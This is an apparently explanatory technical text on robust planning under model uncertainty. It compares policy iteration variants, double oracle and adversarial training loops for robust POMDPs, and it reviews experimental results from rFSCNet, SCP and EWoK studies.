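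When states are hidden, a gap can remain even if the set is convex and rectangular. Suppose a train stands at a platform, departs each minute with an unknown constant probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and reaches the depot in the minute after it departs. After two minutes, it is still at the platform with probability $(1-p)^2$ and at the depot with probability $p$; otherwise it is on the line between them. A robot that cannot see the train must then clean either the platform or the depot, and it receives a penalty of 10 if the train is at the place it chooses.

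If the robot knows $p$, its worst case is $p \approx 0.38$, where both places have an expected penalty of about 3.8. If it doesn't know $p$, its best policy is to toss a coin, which has an expected penalty of at most 5, reached at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The two values differ because $p$ acts twice on a train that stays at the platform, so the penalty there is quadratic in $p$ instead of linear. The gap would close under dynamic nature, where $p$ can change each minute. With a departure probability of 0.5 in the first minute and 0 in the second, the train is equally likely to be at the platform or the depot, so the robot's expected penalty is 5 whatever it does.

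A random choice of model would also close it. If nature chooses between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ by tossing a coin, the robot again faces a penalty of 5, but no single value of $p$ has the same effect. Bovy and colleagues prove that a finite-horizon robust POMDP, treated as a game between the agent and nature, always has a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is an open question whether this also holds for discounted infinite-horizon problems. In either case, a loop that trains on one model at a time could miss the equilibrium.

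### Greedy steps and fixed adversaries

Researchers on two-player games have studied similar loops since the 1960s. For fully observed problems, the *Hoffman–Karp* algorithm, also known as robust policy iteration, repeats two steps:

1. Compute the robust values $V$ of the current policy, letting nature respond to it in full.
2. In every state, choose the action probabilities with the lowest worst-case cost for one step, using $V$ for everything that follows.

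For discounted problems with convex s-rectangular sets, the new policy is never worse than the old one. If the new policy acts for one step and the old policy then takes over, the worst-case cost is no higher than $V$, the old policy's worst-case cost. Repeating this comparison shows that the same holds if the new policy acts for any number of steps, or forever. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$.

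The algorithm is reliable but can be slow, because each evaluation requires solving an entire decision problem for nature. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a shortcut in 1969. Their method also uses the current values to choose the agent's action probabilities and nature's reply in every state, but it then holds both fixed and solves one system of linear equations for the next values. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, recall that van der Wal showed in 1978 that this method can cycle forever.

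Such a loop can occur with only one state. Suppose a workshop can rent a machine for 1.8 a day or use its own. If it uses its own, nature chooses whether the machine works all day at no cost or breaks down, which ends the task with a repair bill worth 9 today. The discount factor is 0.9. Renting forever costs $1.8/(1-0.9) = 18$. Using its own machine costs 9, because nature does best to break it at once. The right value is therefore 9.

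Suppose the shortcut starts with an estimate of 18. Relying on the old machine then looks cheaper than renting. Nature would let the machine work, because another day in the task seems to cost the workshop $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$, which is more than the 9 a breakdown would cost. With both choices fixed, the machine never breaks and the new estimate is 0. Nature would now break the machine for 9, so the workshop prefers to rent for 1.8. Fixing these choices means renting forever, so the estimate returns to 18 and the cycle repeats. Hoffman–Karp also switches from renting to relying on the old machine, but it lets nature choose again before computing the next value. This gives 9, and the policy doesn't change again.

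#### A repair that fails and one that works

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to fix the shortcut by limiting its steps. Their method measures the *Bellman residual*, the difference between the current values and those after one round of robust dynamic programming. If a full step doesn't reduce the sum of squared residuals enough, the method tries shorter and shorter steps in the same direction. In the workshop, the residual is 1.8 at both 18 and 0, so the method rejects the full step; half a step lands exactly on 9.

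Filar and Tolwinski published a proof that their method always converges, but Badger and colleagues found a counterexample with three states and a discount factor of 0.6. In this counterexample, restated with costs instead of the paper's rewards, nature chooses where to send the agent from the start state. One destination costs 0.5 per step forever, and the other earns 0.5 per step forever. Nature should choose the costly one, but if all estimates begin at zero, both destinations have the same estimated cost.

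If the method happens to resolve the tie in favour of the profitable destination, it moves in a bad direction. The sum of squared residuals is 1 at the start. After a fraction $t$ of the full step, the example's numbers give about

$$1 + 0.12\,t + 1.13\,t^2,$$

which is greater than 1 for every positive $t$. No step is short enough, so the search never ends. The proof overlooked the kinks in the residual, where the direction may point uphill. Badger and colleagues add that the method might get stuck without starting on a kink, by taking ever smaller steps towards one.

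Their own method, *residual conditioned policy iteration*, treats the shortcut's result as a proposal:

1. Choose the agent's and nature's actions from the current values, as in the shortcut.
2. Hold both fixed and solve the linear equations for proposed new values.
3. Accept the proposal if its largest residual is at most $\gamma$ times the current one.
4. Otherwise, try to repair it with up to $m$ rounds of robust dynamic programming, where the user sets $m$.
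5. If that would not be enough, discard the proposal and apply one round of robust dynamic programming to the current values.

Apart from small numerical tolerances, the residual shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ every time, so the method cannot cycle. In the workshop with $m = 0$, the method rejects the proposal of 0 six times and lowers its estimate from 18 to 9.57 through ordinary rounds. At that point, breaking the machine becomes the worst case, the proposal changes to 9, and the method accepts it.

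The safeguard takes little time. On inventory problems with 40 to 200 states, the new method took a median of about 85 seconds, compared with more than six hours for ordinary robust dynamic programming. The original shortcut was as fast when it worked, but it cycled between wrong values on some of these problems. Hoffman–Karp was slower than ordinary dynamic programming on a set of small gambling problems (14.4 seconds against 8.7).

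### What is known about pessimistic iterative planning

Pessimistic iterative planning evaluates each policy robustly, as Hoffman–Karp does, but then holds the selected model fixed while it computes a completely new policy. A model that was bad for the old policy may not be bad for the new one.

A fully observed example shows the difference. In the start state, the agent can finish at a cost of 3, as the current policy does, or take a gamble. The gamble leads to state $u$ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise to state $v$. The remaining cost from $v$ is 5. From $u$ it is 10 under the current policy, but another action there costs only 1.

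Since $u$ is worse than $v$ under the old policy, the selected model sends the gamble to $u$ with probability 0.9. Full retraining corrects the action in $u$, so the gamble's expected cost on this model falls to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$, and the new policy takes it. But the worst-case model now sends the gamble to $v$ with probability 0.9, which raises the robust value from 3 to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.6$. A Hoffman–Karp step also corrects the action in $u$, but it evaluates the gamble with the old values, which give 9.5, so it keeps the alternative with a cost of 3.

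In this example the loop recovers in the next round. More generally, it converges if the agent sees the state, no state can occur twice in a trip, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, unplayed actions get their own worst case, and the planner finds the best action in every state. Under these conditions, the first retraining makes the last decision optimal, the second does the same for the decision before it, and so on back to the start. Most of these conditions fail for the tasks that pessimistic iterative planning addresses, where the agent doesn't see the state and can revisit states.

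Galesloot and colleagues were more cautious about convergence in a later version of their paper. In an early preprint, they expected the method to reach a local optimum if each new controller improves on the last and the selected model is truly the worst. They also acknowledged that using a recurrent network doesn't guarantee an improvement. With models A and B, the selected model is always the true worst one, but no new policy has a better robust value than the one before, so the first condition fails.

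The published version calls convergence an open problem. It describes the method as an approximation of a game in which each side responds to the other's latest choice, and notes that if the controllers were deterministic, both sides could be said to have finitely many options. That would not be enough to guarantee convergence, since the example with A and B has only three actions and two models and still does not converge.

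### Smaller steps

The simplest remedy is to move the policy only part of the way before selecting a new model. In the example with A and B, suppose the policy assigns a probability to each of the three actions. On B the actions cost 10, 0 and 4, with an average of 4.67. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1 changes each probability by $\alpha$ times the average cost minus that action's cost. The probability of action 1 falls by $5.33\alpha$, that of action 2 rises by $4.67\alpha$, and that of the safe action rises by $0.67\alpha$. On A, the changes for actions 1 and 2 are swapped, but the safe action's probability again rises by $0.67\alpha$.

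The large swings between actions 1 and 2 cancel out, while the safe action's small gains add up. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a policy that starts by choosing actions 1 and 2 with equal probability takes about 150 steps to get close to the safe action. With a fixed step size, it doesn't settle there exactly, but ends up switching between a 4 percent chance of action 1 and a 4 percent chance of action 2, with a robust value of 4.24. Shrinking the steps removes this remaining error.

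Wang, Ho and Petrik combine small policy steps with an increasingly accurate search for the worst model. Their algorithm accepts any model whose cost is within a tolerance of the maximum, and multiplies the tolerance by at most $\gamma$ after each policy step. A rough search is enough at first, but the policy could oscillate if the tolerance never shrank. They also discuss faster methods that alternate single gradient steps on the policy and the model. These methods are prone to oscillation, which designers usually try to prevent by using very different step sizes for the two updates.

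The theoretical guarantees require a lot of computation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an upper bound proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ on the number of policy steps needed for an error of $\epsilon$. In its analysis, the search for the worst model takes about $n$ rounds at the $n$th policy step, so the bound on the total number of rounds is proportional to $1/\epsilon^8$. Halving the error multiplies the bound on policy steps by 16 and the bound on total rounds by 256. A method may need far fewer steps and rounds in practice.

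### Training on all the models selected so far

The loop can also keep its earlier models and train on their weighted average. Once it has selected both A and B, this produces the safe action only if the weights are roughly equal. If A has weight $q$, the average costs of actions 1 and 2 are $10(1-q)$ and $10q$, so the safe action is best only for $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Counting a model again each time the loop selects it can push $q$ outside this range. After selections of B, A and B, for example, A has weight one third, and action 2 has the lowest average cost.

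Favouring recent models, as Lexpop does, has the same effect. With two models, the newer one gets $5/7$ of the simulators. If the newer model is A, the average cost is 2.86 for action 1 and 4 for the safe action, so a learner that fully minimized this average would choose action 1. Lexpop's limited policy updates may reduce the problem, but the wrong action still has the lower average cost under these weights.

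Minimizing the highest cost over the collected models is safer than minimizing the average. Let $L$ be the lowest worst-case cost that any policy can achieve on the collection. The designer computes a policy that achieves $L$ and evaluates it on the full uncertainty set. If the policy's worst model is already in the collection, its robust value is also $L$, and no policy can do better because the full set contains the collection. If the worst model is new, the designer adds it to the collection and repeats the process. When the uncertainty set is finite, the procedure must end, since each round either adds a new model or proves that the policy is optimal. However, computing the best policy for several POMDPs at once is much harder than planning for one.

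### Double oracle

The *double oracle* algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, keeps a collection of policies as well as one of models. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the cost of every collected policy on every collected model. Solve the resulting matrix game with a linear program, which gives the best random mixture for each side.
2. Find the best policy against the mixture of models, and the worst model for the mixture of policies.
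3. Stop if neither side gains from its new choice. Otherwise, add both to the collections.

Suppose double oracle starts with action 1 and model A. It adds model B in the first round and action 2 in the second. In the third round, it mixes A and B equally, and the best response to this mixture is the safe action. In the fourth, it confirms that neither side can improve. Full retraining never finds the safe action because it responds only to the latest model rather than to a mixture.

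With finitely many deterministic policies and models, the algorithm must eventually stop, but it can take an extremely long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name $n-1$. But because of the extra point, the best response is never more than one above the highest number collected so far, so from a random start the algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to $n$.

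The players can spell out their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. A game with $k$ digits has $n = 2^k$ numbers but needs only a number of states proportional to $k$. Twenty digits give about a million numbers. After the random start, the algorithm has no choices to make, because every best response and every mixture is unique. Zhang and Sandholm also prove exponential bounds for fully observed games and for tree-shaped games, but those bounds assume that the algorithm breaks ties in the least helpful way.

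They designed these games to be difficult and report that the algorithm usually converges quickly in practice. It tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to list. Researchers have applied reinforcement-learning versions to *StarCraft* and a variant of the board game *Stratego*. Other variants guarantee that the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the game tree, although the tree grows exponentially with the length of the task.

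For robust POMDPs, each round of double oracle also takes more computation than a round of the original loop, because the best response to a mixture of models is a policy for a larger POMDP whose hidden state includes the model's identity. With 50 collected models, the aircraft-avoidance task would grow from 13,552 states to about 678,000. Double oracle returns a mixture of controllers, so the robot must draw one at random before each trip, and the guarantee applies to the expected cost over that draw.

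## What experiments show against fixed and random models

The examples in which the loop fails are tiny, so we can't tell from them how often it fails on larger tasks or how much it helps when it works. Galesloot and colleagues tested this on four tasks, comparing rFSCNet with baselines that train the same network in the same way, but on models chosen without regard to the current policy.

### Four tasks with interval uncertainty

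| Task | Goal | States | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Avoid a collision with an intruding aircraft | 13,552 | 37 | 5 |
| Avoid | Keep away from patrols that move at an uncertain speed | 10,225 | 6,968 | 4 |
| Evade | Reach a destination before a faster pursuer catches the robot | 4,261 | 2,202 | 5 |
| Intercept | Meet another robot before it leaves through one of two exits | 4,802 | 2,062 | 4 |

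In Aircraft, the probabilities for the pilot's responsiveness and for the intruder changing direction are uncertain, and both lie in $[0.6, 0.8]$. The other tasks take place on grids, where a move has a probability in $[0.1, 0.4]$ of covering several cells instead of one. Every action has a penalty of 1. A crash or a bad state on the grid adds 100, and in Intercept the agent also receives a penalty of 100 for every step after the other robot has left, according to the earlier preprint by Galesloot and colleagues.

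The four baselines differ only in their training model. The lower-bound baseline gives every transition the lowest probability its interval allows and then distributes the remaining probability. The upper-bound baseline raises transitions to their upper bounds one at a time until no probability is left. The third baseline draws one random model at the start and keeps it, and the fourth draws a new random model in every round.

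"Lower" and "upper" don't mean "easy" and "hard", because the effect of each rule depends on the order in which it handles the transitions. Suppose a move covers two cells with a probability in $[0.1, 0.4]$ and one cell with a probability in $[0.6, 0.9]$. The upper-bound rule gives the double step a probability of $0.4$ if it handles that transition first, and $0.1$ if it handles the single step first.

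Each method ran for 50 rounds with each of 20 random seeds, using QMDP as the teacher and k-means++ to extract at most nine memory nodes. A run's score is the lowest robust value among its controllers. The baselines therefore also benefit from robust evaluation, because it picks the controller they return. A designer who trained on one model and never evaluated the policy against the full uncertainty set would probably do worse than these baselines.

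On Aircraft and Intercept, the loop's median run produced a better controller than at least three quarters of each baseline's runs. On Avoid, the upper-bound baseline did slightly better than the loop, while the other three did very poorly. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that the upper bounds happen to be close to the worst-case probabilities in this task. On Evade, some baselines did better than the loop, so ignoring the uncertainty may be good enough there.

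The result on Avoid still partly supports the loop. Training on the upper-bound model would have given the best controller, but training on the lower-bound model would have given a very bad one, and the intervals don't indicate which to pick. The loop came close to the best controller without requiring the designer to guess.

The baseline that draws a new random model each round is weaker than domain randomization usually is. Its teacher has access to the current model and the network trains only on the newest data, so the network copies a specialist for one random model after another. Ordinary domain randomization mixes many models in the same training data, so the policy has to compromise between them.

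### The midpoint model as a baseline

Those four baselines do not include the nominal model, which most designers would use by default. Galesloot and colleagues included it in an appendix to the preprint, as a baseline trained on the midpoints of the intervals. Both methods there use QMDP and the quantized bottleneck network instead of k-means++. The preprint's figures come from an earlier set of results, so they should not be mixed with the published medians.

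| Task | Loop, median | Midpoint model, median | Loop, best run | Midpoint model, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 102.95 | 105.91 | 101.91 | 104.66 |
| Avoid | 20.19 | 18.83 | 18.57 | 18.39 |
| Evade | 37.96 | 36.64 | 36.98 | 36.06 |
| Intercept | 79.71 | 110.47 | 45.37 | 82.30 |

The loop's median cost is 28 percent lower on Intercept and 3 percent lower on Aircraft, but 7 percent higher on Avoid and 4 percent higher on Evade. With FIB as the teacher, the loop again does better on Intercept and Aircraft and worse on Avoid and Evade.

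The 3 percent reduction in cost on Aircraft understates the improvement, because much of the cost is unavoidable. Even an agent that sees the full state cannot guarantee a cost below 94.24. The midpoint baseline's cost is 11.67 above this bound and the loop's is 8.71 above it, so the loop removes about a quarter of the excess.

On Evade, none of the loop's configurations in the preprint matched the midpoint baseline. The best used k-means++ and had a median of 37.61. On Avoid, k-means++ lowered the loop's median from 20.19 to 18.51, which is better than the baseline's 18.83. But the preprint has no midpoint run with k-means++, so the loop's lead might disappear if both methods used it. Changing the clustering method changed the loop's median by 1.68, more than the 1.36 gap between the baseline and the loop without k-means++. The apparent effect of adversarial training therefore depends on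 how well the extraction preserves what the network has learned.

On Intercept, Galesloot and colleagues found that the changing adversarial models were harder to learn from than a fixed model, but training on them produced more robust controllers. The training losses of the two methods also differed widely on Avoid, where adversarial training produced less robust controllers than fixed-model training, but were similar on Aircraft.

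The loop had more computing time than the baseline, about four times as much on Aircraft. Using that extra time to restart the baseline with other seeds would not close the gap. On Aircraft, the best of 20 midpoint runs (104.66) is worse than the loop's median (102.95), and the same is true on Intercept (82.30 against 79.71). A single, much longer baseline run might do better, but the preprint doesn't test this.

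### Comparison with sequential convex programming

Sequential convex programming (SCP) optimizes a controller of fixed size against the whole uncertainty set by solving a series of convex approximations. It doesn't train on selected models at all. The published version by Galesloot and colleagues gives these robust values, where the bound is the optimal robust value with full observation:

| Task | Bound | SCP, 3 nodes | SCP, 9 nodes | Loop, median | Loop, best run | Loop, interquartile range |
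|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 | 102.10 | 2.69 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 | 18.20 | 0.12 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 | 37.10 | 1.24 |
| Intercept | 16.99 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 | 31.61 | 26.97 |

SCP has only one value per size because it gives the same result on every run with a fixed initialization. A designer can try both sizes and keep the better controller. Compared with that controller's cost, the loop's median cost is 10 percent lower on Aircraft, 9 percent lower on Avoid, practically equal on Evade and 51 percent higher on Intercept.

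The preprint's conclusion was more favourable to the loop. Its median on Evade was 37.61, and Galesloot and colleagues counted three wins in four tasks. In the published version, they claim better results only on a subset of the tasks. The median on Intercept also changed, from 56.20 to 47.82, although both versions describe the same teacher and clustering method. Chance could explain this change, because an interquartile range of 27 over 20 runs would give the median a standard error of roughly 6 if the results were normally distributed.

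The loop's best run on Intercept almost equals SCP's result, so the designer could run all 20 seeds and deploy the best controller. At the preprint's running times, this would take about 14 hours of processor time, while SCP with three nodes took about half an hour.

This comparison tests all of rFSCNet, and adversarial models are only one part of it. On Aircraft, the preprint's midpoint baseline had a median of 105.91, already 10 lower than SCP's 116.03. Training on adversarial models lowered the median by only another 3. Most of the advantage over SCP on this task therefore comes from other parts of the method, such as the teacher and the learned memory. On Evade, the midpoint baseline scored 36.64, better than both the loop and SCP.

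A clearer advantage of rFSCNet is its tolerance of a generous memory limit. Raising the limit from 9 to 16 nodes took SCP's robust value from 116.58 to 157.20 on Aircraft and from 39.78 to 147.39 on Evade. For limits from 3 to 16, rFSCNet's medians stayed between 102.95 and 103.75 on Aircraft and between 37.96 and 38.69 on Evade. (These medians match the preprint's runs with the bottleneck network, so they differ from those in the table.)

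Tuning may also have favoured rFSCNet. Galesloot and colleagues tried several network sizes, batch sizes and learning rates before the final runs, and k-means++ was the clustering method that did best on these same four tasks. They ran SCP with its default settings.

### Average and worst-case training on finite lists

The experiments with finite lists of models are a better test of averaging. Galesloot and colleagues used six tasks to test robust finite-memory policy gradients, which take ten gradient steps on the current worst model and then select a new one. Two of the tasks, both called Obstacles, have obstacles at unknown positions on a grid. In Network, a scheduler sends data packets to several users. In Rover, a Mars rover with an uncertain battery capacity chooses tasks. Avoid, which is not the Avoid task above, has patrols with unknown starting points and behaviour. DPM is the electronic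 component with several power modes.

Solvers for ordinary POMDPs could not handle the full lists, so Galesloot and colleagues drew ten models from each list and trained every method on those. They then computed each policy's exact worst case on both the ten models and the full list. They repeated this with ten different draws and gave each method one hour.

The averaging baseline uses ordinary gradient ascent, with the same kind of optimizer as the robust method. It picks one of the ten models at random at the start of each trip, and the agent does not observe which. This is the usual objective of domain randomization. The table gives relative performance (higher is better) with standard errors. A value of 1 matches worst-case training on the same ten models in the first results column, and worst-case training on the full list in the other two.

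| Task | Models | States | Averaging, tested on the ten | Averaging, tested on the full list | Worst-case training on ten, tested on the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 299 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| Network | 140 | 4,000 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.10 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.39 |
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
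| Obstacles(8,5) | 12,000 | 380 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| DPM | 131,000 | 737 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |

On the ten models, averaging did nearly as well as worst-case training for the three tasks with the shortest lists, and much worse for the other three. Longer lists probably contain more varied models, so ten models drawn from them differ more. The length of the list can't be the direct cause, since both methods trained on only ten models.

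In one run on Obstacles(8,5), the averaging policy's expected costs (negated rewards) on the ten models ranged from 37 to 173, with an average of 119. Worst-case training gave costs from 94 to 149, with an average of 133, so it raised the average cost by 12 percent and lowered the highest by 14 percent. On the full list of models, the highest cost was 230 for the averaging policy and 220 for the worst-case policy, compared with 206 for a policy trained on the full list. Training on a single model can be far worse. One policy trained this way had a cost of 41 on its own model and 766 on the worst model in the full list.

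#### Random selection inside the loop

Galesloot and colleagues also replaced the worst-case selection with a random choice of model in every round and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Their learning curves show that on Network, worst-case selection was only slightly better on average than random selection. On DPM, random selection produced much worse policies, and their performance fluctuated strongly during training.

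The size of the lists may explain the difference. Random draws from a list of 140 models soon include the important ones, while in a list of 131,000 the important models can be very rare.

#### When ten models are enough

On Avoid, the ratio of 1.23 in favor of training on ten models rather than all 1,600 is within the noise, since its standard error is 0.39. The full list might also do badly because some runs started with a poor random policy that took a long time to evaluate, which left less of the hour for improving it.

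Even so, worst-case training on a small sample often works well. On DPM, training on ten models achieved 91 percent of the performance of training on all 131,000. Training a separate policy on each of the ten models and keeping the most robust one generalized less well. With gradient ascent, the policy chosen this way reached 95 percent of the robust method's performance on the ten models but only 46 percent on the full list.

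On Network, the quality of the planner mattered more than the choice of models. SAYNT, a solver for ordinary POMDPs, trained on the average of ten models and scored 1.07 ± 0.01 on the full list of 140, better than worst-case training on all of them.

Some of the low scores may reflect a slow solver, because a method that ran out of time received the score of a uniformly random policy. The experiments also used a fixed step size of 0.1, whereas the paper describes the algorithm with shrinking steps. They added momentum, a decaying average of earlier gradients, to each update and did not reset it when the worst model changed. With a decay factor of 0.9, gradients from earlier models still make up about 35 percent of the update after ten steps on a new model. The updates therefore averaged somewhat over recent models, which may have reduced cycling.

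### Simulated robots with changed physics

Wang and colleagues first tested EWoK, which resamples a simulator's next states, on a small grid where they could compute the right answer. The agent has to walk past a cliff, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9. The best policy is to walk along the edge in the nominal model but to keep away from it in the worst model. EWoK learned nearly the same cautious policy using only samples from the nominal model.

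On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, EWoK did better than domain randomization when the physics differed from the nominal values. EWoK was trained once, with the nominal physics and a little noise. Domain randomization had a separate agent for each parameter, trained on variations of that parameter. The tests changed the noise, the masses of the cart and pole, the length of the pole or the strength of gravity. The pole's length, for example, ranged from half to ten times its nominal value. EWoK did better with both learning algorithms tested, DDQN (40 seeds) and PPO (20 seeds).

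This is good evidence for adversarial resampling, because the competing agents had seen the kind of change used in the test. However, EWoK also got more information from the simulator. It drew 15 possible next states at every step, or 750,000 over the 50,000 training steps with DDQN. Wang and colleagues do not test whether domain randomization would match EWoK if it were given as many simulated states.

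They also tested EWoK on a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. They compared two learning algorithms with and without EWoK, using ten seeds for one and five for the other. When they added a constant push to the actions, the algorithms lost less performance with EWoK. They also generally did better with it when the joints' damping or the lengths of the thigh and torso changed.

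On the running task, EWoK earned less reward than the ordinary algorithm under nominal conditions but more when conditions changed. The temperature $\kappa$ controls this trade-off. A high temperature gave good nominal performance but much worse results when the physics changed. Too low a temperature can make the policy overly cautious. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in their cancer simulations, where the best training strength depended on the test adversary.

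In these experiments, Wang and colleagues change one parameter at a time and average 30 episodes at each setting. They don't search for the worst combination of parameters, so the results don't measure a robust value. Their summary statistic also discards the best and worst quarters of the results. This makes the comparison more stable but can hide occasional failures, which matter most to a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee.

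*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method outperformed other robust reinforcement learning methods and generalized better to physics outside the training range. This is consistent with the results above, but the method combines adversarial next-state values with extra weight on simulators where the policy does badly, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of training model.

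Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy unchanged and use the adversary only during deployment. At every step, their program plans ahead with a learned model and shifts the predicted states towards low values, within a fixed radius. They tested this on Reacher, a robot arm, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, with five seeds each. When they changed properties such as mass, friction or damping, its performance fell less than the unmodified agent's.

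The control experiment used the same planner without the adversarial shifts. In many of the tests, the shifts accounted for the entire improvement, but on Reacher, planning alone helped considerably. Robust methods often add computation as well as an adversary, and without such a control it is easy to credit the adversary with gains from both. The adversary's radius also mattered. On Hopper, results were stable for radii from 0.045 to 0.075 and worse at 0.12.

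### How the scoring could distort the results

The robust values for the four interval tasks are upper bounds and, as in the lamp example, they can exceed the true worst case by more for some controllers than for others. Each run returns the controller with the lowest bound, which favours controllers with tight bounds. Part of the 3-point difference on Aircraft could therefore come from tighter bounds rather than lower costs.

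The designer could check this by searching the uncertainty set for a fixed model on which the midpoint controller performs badly. If its cost exceeded 102.95 on any one model, the loop's median controller would certainly have a lower worst-case cost. Neither version of the paper reports such a search. The finite-list experiments avoid the problem because their worst cases are exact, so their large gains on Obstacles(8,5) and DPM are stronger evidence.

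Keeping the best of 50 controllers could also favour the loop. Training on changing models tends to produce more varied controllers than training on a fixed one, and the best of a varied group can be better even if the group's average is worse. The baseline with a new random model in every round has this advantage too, yet it did worse than the loop on Aircraft and Intercept, so variety alone doesn't explain the loop's gains there.

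Both versions of the rFSCNet paper compare only robust values, so they don't show how much performance the loop's controllers lose on the nominal model. In the other experiments the loss was sometimes noticeable, as on the running task and in the average cost on Obstacles(8,5).

The number of tasks is a bigger limitation than the number of seeds. Training with twenty seeds shows how much the result varies on the same task, but not whether it holds on other tasks. The two studies together cover only four interval tasks and six finite lists, several of which are small grid worlds, and the studies share authors.

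### Which tasks are likely to benefit

With so few tasks, any rule for predicting when robust training helps is tentative. The clearest requirement is that the best policy differs between models. On Obstacles(8,5), a policy that suits one model can be disastrous on another, so robust training has a lot to improve. A designer can test for this before robust training by training a separate policy on each of a few models and evaluating it on the others. If the policies perform about equally well on each model, a fixed model is probably good enough.

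Adversarial selection also has to find damaging models that random draws would miss. This seems to be the difference between Network, with 140 models, and DPM, with 131,000. Even in a large set, simpler methods can find the damaging models if they are common or if the designer can easily guess the worst one. The upper-bound baseline on Avoid may be a lucky guess.

The lower bound with full observation can rule out a large gain. On the interval version of Avoid, the midpoint baseline's median is 18.83 and the bound is 18.05, so no method could lower the median by more than about 4 percent. Room for improvement doesn't guarantee that the loop will help, though. The bound allows the midpoint baseline to improve by up to 11 percent on Aircraft and 15 percent on Evade, but the loop helped only on Aircraft.

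Finally, the rest of the method has to be good enough to use the selected models. Slow evaluation leaves time for only a few rounds, as in some runs on the finite-list version of Avoid, and poor extraction can lose the benefit of a better training model. The loop can still help when the teacher is weak. On Intercept, it beat every baseline even though its teacher ignores the value of information. But SCP with three nodes did better still, so on that task a designer might gain more from a better planner than from a better adversary.
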